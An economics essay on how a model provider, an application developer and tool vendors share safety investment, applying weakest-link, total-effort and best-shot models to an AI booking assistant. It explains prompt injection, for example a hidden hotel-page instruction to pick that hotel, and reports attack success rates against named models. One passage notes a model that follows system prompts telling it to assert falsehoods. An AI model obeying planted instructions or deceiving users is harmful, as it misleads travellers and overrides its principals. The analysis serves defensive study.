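# Weakest Link or Total Effort: Who Invests in Safety When an AI System Has a Model Provider, a Developer and Tool Vendors

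## What does each firm contribute to the safety of a deployed AI system?

A deployed AI system is software that people use, such as a customer-service chatbot, in which a machine-learning model does part of the work. Few companies now build a whole system themselves. One firm trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it, another builds a product around the model, and others supply the payment services, databases and web searches that the product uses. Each firm can make harm less likely, but it pays for its own precautions while the others share the benefit. Economists study such arrangements as public goods problems, and their main worry is that everyone involved will do too little.

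### How firms assemble AI systems

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues observe in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) that most AI systems are no longer the work of a single organisation. They give the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a large language model (a model that learns to produce text from very large amounts of it), and the app's maker adapts that model with records from two unrelated hospitals. That makes four contributors, not counting whoever supplies the computing power. Outsourcing in machine learning began with data labelling and sped up after 2022, when general-purpose models made it far cheaper to adapt someone else's model than to train one.

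Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) produced the newest map of these relationships in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They used a language model to extract ties between organisations from more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations. Some chains run through several firms. ByteDance, for example, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. Among the 1,204 companies with ties that concern models, the best-connected tenth account for about 85% of those ties. The search started from 36 model providers, so the map is densest around those firms. The map also counts ties rather than money, and Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show even more concentration.

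AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software, depend on even fewer providers. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Apart from those made by the leading AI laboratories and Chinese developers, nearly all ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini.

A firm that buys a model can still add a lot to the system. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes how the consultancy KPMG bought an assistant that the software company SAP sells to anyone, including KPMG's competitors, and connected it to 200,000 pages of KPMG's own records of past projects. KPMG chose what information to give the assistant but trained no model. AI systems also depend on ordinary software, most of it invisible to the buyer. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*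 (2026) counted 4,664 direct and 11,508 indirect dependencies in one reference set of 48 open-source projects.

### A booking assistant and the firms behind it

Suppose a travel company offers a booking assistant on its website. A traveller asks for four nights in Lisbon for under €600. The assistant searches the web, reads hotel pages, proposes a room and, once the traveller agrees, pays for it. The travel company is the *application developer*, the firm that builds the product and offers it to users. It buys access to a language model from a *model provider*. The *tool vendors* are a payment firm, which supplies the tool that charges the card, and a search firm, which supplies the web pages.

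The provider's safety effort goes into the model itself. It can train the model to refuse fraudulent requests and disregard suspicious instructions, test it before release, and write usage rules for its customers. Any resulting safety improvement reaches every product that runs on the model, and the booking assistant may be one of thousands.

The travel company decides what the assistant may do with the model's output. It can cap the price of a booking, filter inputs and outputs, and require a person to approve each payment. These controls vary widely between agents. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, four browser-based agents ask for approval only at risky steps such as logins and payments, and eight consumer agents limit what their tools can do. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents mostly offer these protections as optional modules that the business must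 switch on.

Tool vendors can write secure code, check incoming requests and keep harmful content out of what their tools return. The payment firm could refuse a charge above a set amount, and the search firm could drop pages it knows to be malicious.

Developers increasingly connect these parts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic donated it in 2025 to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, according to the MCP project's blog. The standard saves the travel company from writing a separate connection for each service. The payment firm runs an MCP "server" that lists the available functions and describes them in words. The booking assistant, as "host", passes those descriptions to the model, which can then request a charge. Twenty of the 30 agents in the index support MCP, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP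 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, a fourfold rise within the year.

The Model Context Protocol specification assigns safety work to particular firms. The host must get the user's explicit consent before it calls any tool, and developers should distrust a tool's description unless it comes from a server they trust. According to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce these principles, and the resulting division of duties became openly disputed in 2026.

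### Why one attack can involve every firm

The clearest case of shared exposure is *prompt injection*, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model will read, and the model follows them. A hotel's web page might contain a hidden instruction for any AI system reading it to choose that hotel whatever the price.

The weakness arises because a language model does not separate commands from data. It receives the travel company's instructions, the traveller's request and the hotel's page as one run of text and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, the attacker types commands into a form that should hold only data, and programmers can stop it by keeping the two strictly apart. The NCSC concluded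 that complete prevention of prompt injection may never be possible. The Record quoted its advice to treat the attack as a "residual risk" and manage it through careful design, building and operation. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit body for software security, still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

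If no single fix exists, several firms have to contribute to the defence. In the hotel example, the search firm could have dropped the page, and the provider could have trained the model to ignore most such text. The travel company could have asked the traveller to confirm the price, and the payment firm could have rejected an unusual charge. Any one of these might have been enough, but each firm may be counting on another to act. *MCP Security Considerations* (2026), an individual author's draft on the site of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes two such assumptions. Those on the application's side assume the tool will keep its effects within proper limits, while those on the tool's side assume the application will send only vetted requests. According to the draft, both assumptions often fail in practice.

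### What the firms can see of each other, and who bears the loss

Firms could correct for one another's gaps if they knew about them, but mostly they do not. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) points out that each party typically sees and controls only the components it manages. The travel company can query the model, but it cannot inspect the training data or repeat the provider's internal tests. It depends on what the provider publishes, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that transparency about general-purpose models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. Agents are no better documented, and Staufer and colleagues found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of their 30 agents.

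Firms downstream are just as poorly informed. HubSpot, a business-software company, lets its customers set up agents that run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues note that the platform cannot foresee every use its customers will make of these agents, and that the customers cannot inspect the model. They add that this ignorance can be useful, since a firm that cannot rely on its partners may build stronger defences of its own. A firm that makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, can coordinate the two but still has little control over outside tools.

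Hopkins and colleagues describe two further problems formally, using a graph of the supply chain in which each component is a point and an arrow runs from it to whatever depends on it. The first problem is that a firm knows only the points a few arrows upstream, so it can miss what they call hidden interactions. If the search firm summarised its pages with the same provider's model, one flaw in that model would affect the booking assistant twice, and the travel company would have no reason to look for it. The second problem is dispersed control. When the provider updates its model, the assistant may behave differently, and the travel company may be unable to restore the old behaviour on its own.

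When something goes wrong, the loss may not fall on the firm that could most easily have prevented it. A traveller with a wrong charge will complain to the travel company, which may refund the money and lose the customer, while the provider has already collected its fee. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) formally models this pattern with competing travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. In the basic version, the agencies bear all the losses from an accident, which affects the provider only through the fees it can negotiate. Tsoy assumes this because outsiders find it hard to hold a provider responsible when it does not control how its customers deploy the model. An extension drops the assumption. Real contracts and courts can divide the loss in other ways. Some of it may also fall on people who have no contract with any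 of the firms, such as a companion whose passport details the assistant leaks, or a small hotel that holds a room for a false booking.

### Why separate firms may do too little

A *public good* is something that one party can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from enjoying. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues use this standard definition in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They are writing about nations and whole industries, but the same logic holds among the firms behind one product. If the booking assistant gets through a year without a scandal, the provider and the payment firm benefit along with the travel company, which cannot keep that benefit to itself. Not everything to do with safety is a public good, since a vendor can sell a filter to paying customers only.

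Blomquist and colleagues explain that markets may supply too little safety because a firm that takes a precaution pays the whole cost but captures only part of the gain. In a two-firm example with invented figures, the provider and the travel company can each add one safeguard for $60,000 a year. Each safeguard raises the chance of a year without serious failure by ten percentage points, and such a year is worth $400,000 to each firm. A safeguard is therefore worth $40,000 a year to each firm, whichever one pays for it. The table shows what each firm gains or loses, in thousands of dollars, compared with having no safeguards.

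| | Travel company adds its safeguard | Travel company does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider adds its safeguard** | provider +20, company +20 | provider −20, company +40 |
| **Provider does not** | provider +40, company −20 | provider 0, company 0 |

The provider and the travel company each come out $20,000 ahead by leaving out their own safeguard, whatever the other does, so neither adds one. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Both firms would be better off if both added safeguards (the top left corner), but neither can bring that about alone.

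How much a firm contributes to safety depends on its *benefit-cost ratio*, the value it puts on a working system divided by its cost per unit of safety effort. With these figures, a firm pays for a safeguard only when its ratio exceeds 10. If one safeguard counts as one unit, both firms have a ratio of about 6.7, so neither pays for one. Now suppose the travel company's brand is at stake, so that a good year is worth $1 million to it. Its ratio rises to almost 17, and it adds its safeguard whatever the provider does. The provider still adds nothing but gains $40,000 from the travel company's safeguard. This is *free riding*, which means doing less because the effort of others already provides the benefit. Neither firm buys a second safeguard, although it would be worth $140,000 to the two firms together, more than twice its cost.

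A separate problem is the *externality*, an effect on someone who had no part in the decision. Under the first set of figures, a serious failure might also cost travellers and hotels $300,000 that no one repays. A safeguard that costs $100,000 could then be worth $80,000 to the two firms together and $30,000 to the outsiders. It is worth having because its total benefit is $110,000, but the firms would turn it down even if they merged. A good contract between the provider and the travel company could end the free riding, but it would not lead them to adopt this safeguard.

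All of these sums rest on the assumption that each safeguard adds its ten points regardless of what the other firm has done, which may well be false. The traveller's confirmation of every price might catch nearly all the errors that the provider's training would have prevented, in which case the training adds little. Or careful training might make no difference because the payment tool has a vulnerability in its code. Harm can even arise when no single part has an obvious fault. Neumann and Singh imagine a workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes of feeling overwhelmed. One component retrieves messages about late nights and deadlines, another classifies the case as a crisis, a third writes a response to match, and a passing complaint ends as a formal report. Safety might depend on the least careful firm, the sum of everyone's work or the best single safeguard. Which of these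 applies affects which firm has reason to hold back and what a remedy would have to fix.

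## What do the weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot models predict?

In the two-firm example, each safeguard added ten percentage points whatever the other firm had done. Without that assumption, we need a rule for combining several firms' efforts into one level of safety. Economists traditionally used only addition. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) proposed two more rules for public goods in general. Under the weakest-link rule, a community gets only as much of the good as its least generous member provides, while under the best-shot rule it gets as much as its most generous member provides.

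Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's main illustration of a weakest link, in which the inhabitants of a low-lying island each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast, and the sea floods everyone once it tops the lowest dyke. The best-shot rule suits cases where any member of a community might win a single prize that matters to everyone. Hirshleifer concluded that communities come closer to the ideal amount of a public good under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together, and fall furthest short under the best-shot rule. The weakest-link result might explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival can depend on each person doing their duty.

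The economist Hal Varian later applied the three rules to computer systems in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a 2002 workshop paper. He worked out how much effort each party would make under each rule and compared the result with what would be best for all of them. Azouvi and Hicks, in *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability*, suggest that in software development, a program's correctness depends on the developer who introduces the bugs (weakest link), the search for vulnerabilities depends on all the testers together (total effort), and the design depends on the system's architect (best shot).

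### The model and a three-firm example

Each firm i chooses a level of safety effort xᵢ and pays cᵢ for each unit of it. A function F combines the firms' efforts into one number, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. If it does work, firm i receives a value vᵢ. The firm's expected payoff is therefore

vᵢ × P(F) − cᵢ × xᵢ

where F is the sum of the efforts under total effort, the smallest under weakest link and the largest under best shot. Varian assumes that P rises with F but by less and less, so that early precautions achieve more than later ones.

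For a worked example, let P(F) = 1 − e^(−F). With no effort, the system is certain to fail, and each additional 0.69 units of F (the natural logarithm of 2) halves the chance of failure. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) studies security spending with the same combination of exponential risk and linear cost. The firms are the model provider, the application developer and one tool vendor from the booking assistant. Their figures are invented and could stand for units of $100,000.

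| | Value of a working system (v) | Cost per unit of effort (c) | Benefit-cost ratio (v/c) | Effort if alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 10 | 2 | 5 | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 |
| Developer | 6 | 1 | 6 | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 |
| Vendor | 2 | 1 | 2 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The last column comes from asking what a firm would do if the system's safety depended on it alone. A little more effort raises the probability of success at the rate P′(F), the slope of P, which here is e^(−F). The firm keeps adding effort as long as the extra value exceeds the extra cost, and stops when

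v × e^(−F) = c, which gives F = ln(v/c)

Economists call this the first-order condition. Since e^(−F) is also the chance of failure, a firm acting alone stops investing when that chance has fallen to c/v, which is one divided by its benefit-cost ratio. The developer would accept a one-in-six chance of failure, the provider one in five and the vendor one in two.

The *social optimum* is the set of efforts that maximizes the three firms' combined payoff, and it can be found by applying the same reasoning to that total. A working system is worth 10 + 6 + 2 = 18 to the group, so the group should accept only a much lower chance of failure than any firm would accept alone.

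### Total effort: one firm does all the work

When efforts add up, each firm counts the others' effort towards its own target. Suppose the provider puts in 1 unit. The developer wants a total of 1.79, so it adds 0.79. At that total the chance of failure is one in six, and the provider's last bit of effort is worth only 10/6 ≈ 1.67 per unit to it but costs 2. So the provider cuts back, the developer fills the gap, and this continues until the provider does nothing. The vendor drops out for the same reason. In the only Nash equilibrium, the developer supplies ln 6 by itself and the system works with probability 0.83.

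Varian's general result is that the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio determines the system's reliability and everyone else free rides. The provider gains most from a working system, but its effort costs twice as much, so its ratio is lower and it contributes nothing. It also gets the highest payoff, 8.33 against the developer's 3.21.

For the group, one more unit of effort is worth 18 × e^(−F), and the cheapest unit costs 1. The group does best with a total of ln 18 ≈ 2.89 units, all from firms whose cost per unit is 1, and the system would then work with probability 0.94. The developer stops too early because it ignores the 12 that the other two firms gain from a working system.

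Sometimes the work is also done by a firm other than the one with the lowest costs. If a working system were worth 14 to the provider instead of 10, the provider's ratio would be 7, the highest of the three. The provider would then supply all the effort at a cost of 2 per unit, and the developer would supply none, even though it could do the same work for half as much.

This complete free riding results partly from assuming that each unit of effort costs a firm the same as the one before. Azouvi and Hicks point out that this linear form leaves out fixed costs and anything more complicated. Suppose instead that each additional unit costs more, so that x units cost cx²/2. All three firms then contribute in equilibrium: the developer 0.88 units, the provider 0.74 and the vendor 0.29. The system still falls short of the optimum, working with probability 0.85 rather than 0.94, but the developer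 now does slightly less than half the work. I expect real firms to be closer to this case than to the linear one, since a firm's first precautions are usually its cheapest.

### Weakest link: the least motivated firm sets the level

In the weakest-link model, the system is only as safe as its least careful firm. Effort above the lowest level achieves nothing, so each firm matches the lowest effort among the others, up to the amount it would choose alone. The firm with the lowest benefit-cost ratio now determines reliability. Here that is the vendor, which stops at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The provider and the developer would both put in more effort if the vendor did, but otherwise have no reason to. At best, all three settle at 0.69 and the system works half the time.

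All three firms make the same effort in this equilibrium, so none is free riding. But their effort is below the optimum, because the vendor considers only its own 2 out of the group's 18. One more unit from every firm costs 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and is worth 18 × e^(−x), so the best common effort is ln 4.5 ≈ 1.50, which gives a probability of 0.78. The best probability under total effort is higher, at 0.94, because, as Varian explains, safety is inherently more expensive when every party has to pay for it.

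Raising its effort from 0.69 to 1.50 would leave the vendor about 0.25 worse off, since the extra effort costs 0.81 and brings it only 0.56. The provider and the developer would together gain about 2.0, so they could easily afford to pay the vendor to do more, if they could check that it did.

Another difficulty in the weakest-link case is that 0.69 is only the best of many equilibria. Suppose all three firms make an effort of 0.4, so that the system works a third of the time. A firm that alone does more pays for the extra effort without raising the minimum. A firm that does slightly less saves its cost per unit of effort but loses value at a rate of v × e^(−0.4), or about 0.67v. The vendor would lose 1.34 for every 1 it saved, and the other two would lose even more relative to their savings, so no firm gains by changing its effort. The same argument holds for every common effort from zero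 up to ln 2, above which the vendor would cut back. Even at zero, where the system is certain to fail, no firm can make it more likely to work by raising its effort alone.

Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to a diagram in the original article, places the outcome at the top of this range. Varian does too, arguing that every party prefers it. This is plausible if the firms trust one another, but a cautious firm might reason differently. Brooks reproduces a textbook game in which two players can each give up 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 if both do. A player who contributes alone loses 1, so contributing is worthwhile only if the other player is more than 50% likely to contribute.

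### Best shot: each firm would like another to act

Under best shot, only the largest effort counts. In one equilibrium, as under total effort, the developer supplies ln 6, the others supply nothing, and the system works with probability 0.83. Varian covers best shot in two sentences in the 2002 paper's discussion of equilibrium. He treats it as equivalent to total effort, with the party that has the highest benefit-cost ratio as the only contributor.

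That overlooks a second equilibrium, in which the provider acts alone. Suppose the provider supplies ln 5, so that the system works with probability 0.80. The developer would prefer 0.83. Under total effort it could add 0.18 units to the provider's work, but under best shot it would have to supply the full 1.79 itself, for a payoff of 3.21. It does nothing, because that gives it 6 × 0.80 = 4.80. The vendor has even less reason to act, and ln 5 is the provider's best choice when no one else acts.

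The vendor cannot take the same role. If the vendor alone invested ln 2, the developer would get 3.00 by investing nothing and 3.21 by investing, so it would invest. In general, a firm with a lower ratio can be the only investor if it invests enough that no other firm would gain by starting from nothing.

The developer and the provider each prefer the equilibrium in which the other acts. If both wait, the system fails, and if both act, one of them wastes its money. The optimum is again an investment of ln 18 by a single firm whose cost is 1.

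| Rule | Equilibrium | Probability that the system works | Best for the three firms | Probability that the system works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Developer alone, ln 6 | 0.83 | ln 18 in total | 0.94 |
| Weakest link | Any common effort from 0 to ln 2 | 0 to 0.50 | ln 4.5 from each | 0.78 |
| Best shot | Developer alone, ln 6, or provider alone, ln 5 | 0.83 or 0.80 | ln 18 from one firm | 0.94 |

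Hirshleifer ranks the weakest-link rule as the least damaging, but here it is the most damaging because the firms differ so much. If all three firms were identical to the developer, the best weakest-link equilibrium and the optimum would both be ln 6, leaving no gap. When the developer is the one to act, best shot does no worse than total effort, but only because costs are linear. With the rising costs described above, the developer acting alone under best shot would achieve 0.76 against an optimum of 0.88, a larger gap than under total effort.

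Some experimental evidence supports the original ranking. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play all three versions in turn, expecting the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. The results strongly confirmed this. But less free riding doesn't always mean more safety. In the three-firm example, the rule with no free riding produces the least safe system.

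### What happens as more firms join

The booking assistant might call on ten outside tools instead of one. Varian considers a group whose members all value the system equally but have different costs of effort. A larger group is more likely to include someone with very low costs and someone with very high costs. Larger systems therefore tend to be more reliable under total effort, where the lowest cost determines the outcome, and less reliable under weakest link, where the highest cost does.

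Suppose a search firm joins the three-firm example with a value of 1.2 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort. Under total effort nothing changes, and the developer still supplies ln 6. Under weakest link, effort in the best equilibrium drops from ln 2 to ln 1.2, and the probability that the system works falls from 0.50 to 0.17. At the optimum, that probability falls much less, from 0.78 to 0.74. If the search firm's value were below its cost per unit, it would make no effort, and the system would be certain to fail.

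The pattern is different if all the firms are identical. Under total effort, the shortfall grows with the number of firms. Ten copies of the developer supply a total of ln 6 in equilibrium, the same as one copy would, while the optimum rises to ln 60 and a probability of 0.98. Under weakest link, the best equilibrium and the optimum are both ln 6 from every firm, regardless of the number of firms. But reaching that equilibrium may get harder as the number grows. If a firm thinks each partner is 95% likely to keep up, independently of the rest, it can be 90% sure that two partners will both keep up, but only 63% sure that all nine will if it has nine.

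Adding firms can also backfire when any one of them would be enough. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, showed that free riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. Suppose that several identical firms could each run a check that catches every problem, at a cost of one-sixth of what a working system is worth to them, and that they cannot agree on who should do it. In the equilibrium where all firms skip the check with the same probability, each faces a one-in-six chance that no other firm will run it. A single firm would always run the check. With two firms, there is a 3% chance that neither runs it. The chance that nobody runs it rises to 7% with three firms and 14% with ten.

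### What happens when firms move in turn

So far we have assumed that the firms choose their efforts at the same time, but a provider normally trains its model before a travel company builds on it. In Tsoy's model of an AI supply chain, the provider also moves first. The firms' efforts add up, and the provider may invest too little.

Under total effort, whoever moves first can commit to doing nothing. With only a provider and a developer, if the developer goes first and does nothing, the provider's best response is to supply ln 5 of effort. The developer then gets 4.80 instead of the 3.21 it would get by doing the work, and the probability that the system works drops from 0.83 to 0.80. When the two choose simultaneously, the developer cannot make this commitment, because the provider knows that the developer would rather do the work than let the system fail. Varian shows that under total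 effort, moving in turn never produces more reliability than moving together, and sometimes produces less. If the parties do move in turn, reliability is highest when the one with the lower benefit-cost ratio goes first.

A first mover does not always free ride. If only the vendor moved after the developer, the developer could do nothing, rely on the vendor's effort of ln 2, and get a payoff of 3.00. It would do the work itself instead, because that gives it a payoff of 3.21.

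The firms can even be better off with a less reliable system. Suppose the provider's value is 14 and the developer is again the only other firm. If they choose at the same time, the provider makes all the effort and the system works with probability 0.86. If the provider goes first, it leaves the work to the developer and the probability falls to 0.83. But the developer's effort costs half as much, so the two firms' combined payoff rises from 13.3 to 14.9.

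Under weakest link, it helps if the firms move in turn. The provider knows that the vendor will match it only up to ln 2, so it chooses ln 2, and the others follow. The worse equilibria disappear because a first mover that sets a higher level no longer has to fear being the only careful firm. The system still works only half the time, because the order of moves does not change the vendor's priorities. Under best shot, the first mover can decline to invest and leave it to another firm.

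Firms that cannot take turns investing might commit to a rule instead of an amount. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) analyses games in which each player submits a rule for responding to the others' investments. In weakest-link games, matching the lowest investment among the other players stands out as the rule to submit. A firm that commits to it no longer risks wasting money on safety because a less careful partner invested less.

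People do not follow the total-effort prediction exactly. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports an experiment in which pairs of players contributed less in total when they moved in turn than when they moved at the same time, as predicted. However, some second movers punished a low first contribution by giving less than was in their own interest. First movers therefore gave more than the theory predicts and had no advantage from going first. A travel company that depends on a particular model may find such punishment too expensive.

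### The assumptions behind these results

The firms in these models know one another's values and costs, and a second mover sees what the first has done. Neither is generally true of AI systems, whose makers mostly see only their own components. If the developer cannot observe how much safety work the provider did, the provider gains no strategic advantage from moving first, and the benefit of taking turns under weakest link also disappears. However, *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) finds that early contributors are warier of free riding on later ones when they do not know how much those later contributors care, and moving in turn may then raise the expected total.

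The models also hold the values, the costs and the set of firms fixed. In practice, a developer can replace a careless vendor. If the new vendor had a value of 4 and the same cost of 1, effort in the best weakest-link equilibrium would rise from ln 2 to ln 4, and the system would work with probability 0.75. The developer would be about 0.8 better off, so it might accept a higher price for the new vendor's tool.

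Another assumption is that no firm can protect itself separately. Brooks objects to the island example on this point, because a landowner can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the side facing the neighbour, so that the neighbour's low dyke no longer matters to them. A developer does something similar when it isolates a vendor's tool from the rest of its product, and the weakest-link prediction would not apply to the parts this protects.

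The social optimum calculated here counts only the firms' payoffs. Suppose that a working system also spares travellers and hotels losses of 9. The optimum under total effort then rises from ln 18 to ln 27, which gives a probability of 0.96 that the system works. Under weakest link it rises from ln 4.5 to ln 6.75, which gives 0.85. The equilibria don't change, because none of the firms bears those losses. Varian also examines which fines and standards of care would lead the parties to the optimum, but he too counts only harm to the parties themselves.

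Finally, P depends only on the firms' efforts, as if failures were accidents, but someone who plants a prompt injection will respond to the defences. Varian sketches a version with one defender and one attacker, in which the outcome depends on the difference between their efforts. If the defender's cost is a smaller share of its stake than the attacker's is, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. Otherwise the defender has to make its maximum effort. The developer's cost is a sixth of its value, so an attacker whose cost was a tenth of the possible gain would force the developer to its maximum, and hiding a sentence in a web page takes very little work.

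## Which of these models fits a deployed AI system?

All three models fit, each for a different kind of failure, because the firms' efforts combine differently in each case. The booking assistant might misread a hotel's cancellation terms, a criminal might take over one of its tools, or a web page might carry a planted instruction.

| Failure | What prevents it | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or harmful answer in ordinary use | Better training by the provider, better checks by the developer, or some of each | Total effort |
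| Compromised tool that runs with full permissions | Only the security of that tool's vendor | Weakest link |
| Planted instruction that must get past several safeguards | Any one safeguard that stops it | Best shot |

The match is rough in every row. It depends partly on the developer, who can move a failure from one row to another by changing what the assistant is allowed to do.

### Wrong and harmful answers in ordinary use

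Suppose the assistant wrongly tells 4% of travellers that they can cancel for free. The provider could halve that rate by training the model to read terms more carefully. The developer could halve it by having separate software compare each answer with the hotel's terms. Either measure alone would cut the rate to 2%, and both together would cut it to about 1%. As in the three-firm example of total effort, it makes no difference which firm halves the rate.

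Some published tests fit this pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports the company's tests of the model before its September release. On Anthropic's own chat site, the model receives safety instructions in its system prompt, the standing text that an application sends ahead of the user's words. These instructions improved its handling of harmful requests beyond what training alone had achieved, as Anthropic had also reported for Claude Opus 5 in July. Any developer can write a system prompt, so a separate firm could add this kind of effort. However, Anthropic's instructions made no clear difference in long conversations about elections, where the model responded appropriately 90% of the time without them and 88% with them, a difference well within the margin of error.

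A developer can also undo some of the provider's work. Anthropic found that the new model was more likely than its recent predecessors to follow system prompts that told it to assert falsehoods it judged fairly harmless. A travel company could use this to make the assistant describe every hotel as nearly full. Varian's model doesn't allow for negative effort, so it cannot represent such a firm.

A more basic objection to the total-effort reading is that sometimes only one firm can catch an error. If the search firm's index still lists a hotel that closed last year, the provider and the developer may have no way of knowing. For facts that come from a single source, even ordinary use follows the weakest-link rule. But many errors, including the misread cancellation terms, leave evidence that more than one firm could check, and the total-effort reading fits those reasonably well.

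### Tools that run with full permissions

Now suppose the travel company gives every tool the same broad access, including to the traveller's card and passport details. Anyone who takes over one tool then has all of that access. The intruder doesn't need to deceive the model or break into another tool, so neither the provider's training nor the quality of the other vendors' code matters. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, describe a similar weakness in company networks, where one weak password or infected computer can let an attacker through the perimeter, and the attacker can often use that first success to get further.

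Suppose three vendors' defences stop 90%, 80% and 50% of break-in attempts. An attacker who makes one attempt, at the weakest vendor, succeeds half the time, as the weakest-link rule predicts. An attacker who can try all three vendors gets in 64% of the time if the outcomes are independent, because all three defences hold with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

The weakest-link rule therefore understates the danger of having many entrances, but it is right that effort helps most at the weakest one. Raising the best vendor from 90% to 99% lowers the attacker's chance of success only from 64% to 60%, while raising the worst from 50% to 80% lowers it to 42%.

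The case for treating the whole system as a weakest-link problem is that attackers look for the easiest way in. A provider may spend heavily on its model's safety and still see the product fail because of a small vendor with little at stake. This argument is strong if each tool can do serious damage by itself, which usually results from a design decision that the developer can often change.

### Safeguards that an attack must pass in turn

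The same three percentages give a very different result if they belong to successive safeguards. Suppose the provider's training stops 90% of planted instructions, the developer's filter stops 80%, and the payment firm's spending rules stop 50%. An attack that must get past all three succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%. This calculation also assumes independence, meaning that an attack that beats one safeguard is no more likely than any other to beat the next.

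A single attack fits the best-shot model when any one safeguard can stop it. Over many attacks, independent safeguards are another case of total effort. In the three-firm model, stopping 90%, 80% and 50% of attacks takes ln 10, ln 5 and ln 2 units of effort. Multiplying the failure rates is the same as adding these efforts, which gives a total of ln 100 and a failure rate of 1%. Best shot would predict 10%, the failure rate of the best safeguard.

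The pure best-shot model applies when the safeguards share all their weaknesses. If every attack that beats the provider's training also beats the filter and the spending rules, then 10% of attacks succeed and the two weaker safeguards stop no additional attacks.

Even a partial overlap in what the safeguards miss can greatly weaken their combined protection. Suppose that 5% of all attacks use a disguise that none of the three safeguards recognises, and that the safeguards fail independently on the rest. If they still stop 90%, 80% and 50% of attacks overall, testing each one separately would not reveal the overlap. Together, however, they would let through 5.4% of attacks, nearly all of them disguised, compared with 1% if all their failures were independent.

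The overlap also affects who invests. If the filter is independent of the provider's training and there are no spending rules, it cuts successful attacks from 10% to 2%, which may be well worth its price to the travel company. If it stops only attacks that the training already stops, the company has no reason to buy it.

Safeguards are likely to share weaknesses when one depends on another. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, a November 2026 paper, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with and without a warning in its prompt about planted instructions. In its simulation based on the measured rates, attackers with ten attempts succeeded 99.8% of the time without the warning and 99.5% with it. The warning was just more text for the model to follow, so it could work no better than the model's ability to tell whose instructions to obey. A larger model would probably do better,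 but the warning would still depend on that ability.

Firms can also share weaknesses because they buy the same components. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, point out that uniform software makes it easy for an attacker to repeat an attack. Most of the agents in the 2025 index relied on three model families, and the same attack text can work even on different models. The security firm Gray Swan built a benchmark from 1,804 planted instructions that had worked well across several models.

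### How well models resist attacks without extra safeguards

Most tests report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model carries out the planted instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition to attack models. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 16.2% when it operated a computer and 8.9% when it called tools. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 carried out harmful actions only 1% to 3% of the time, but remained vulnerable to persistent attackers.

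*INFUSE* (October 2026), a benchmark with 40 tasks, found an average success rate of 19.6% across model families, with large differences between tasks. A language model judged success for that figure, while fixed checks on the same runs gave 15.4%.

Recent models vary widely in how well they resist attacks. Anthropic reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. A developer's choice of provider can therefore matter more than many of its own precautions.

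The risk of a breach also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

Attackers who adapt to a defence do better than those who reuse old attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The filter reduced the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from under 10% to zero, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A developer who tested only the fixed set would have concluded that the problem was solved.

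### What added safeguards contribute

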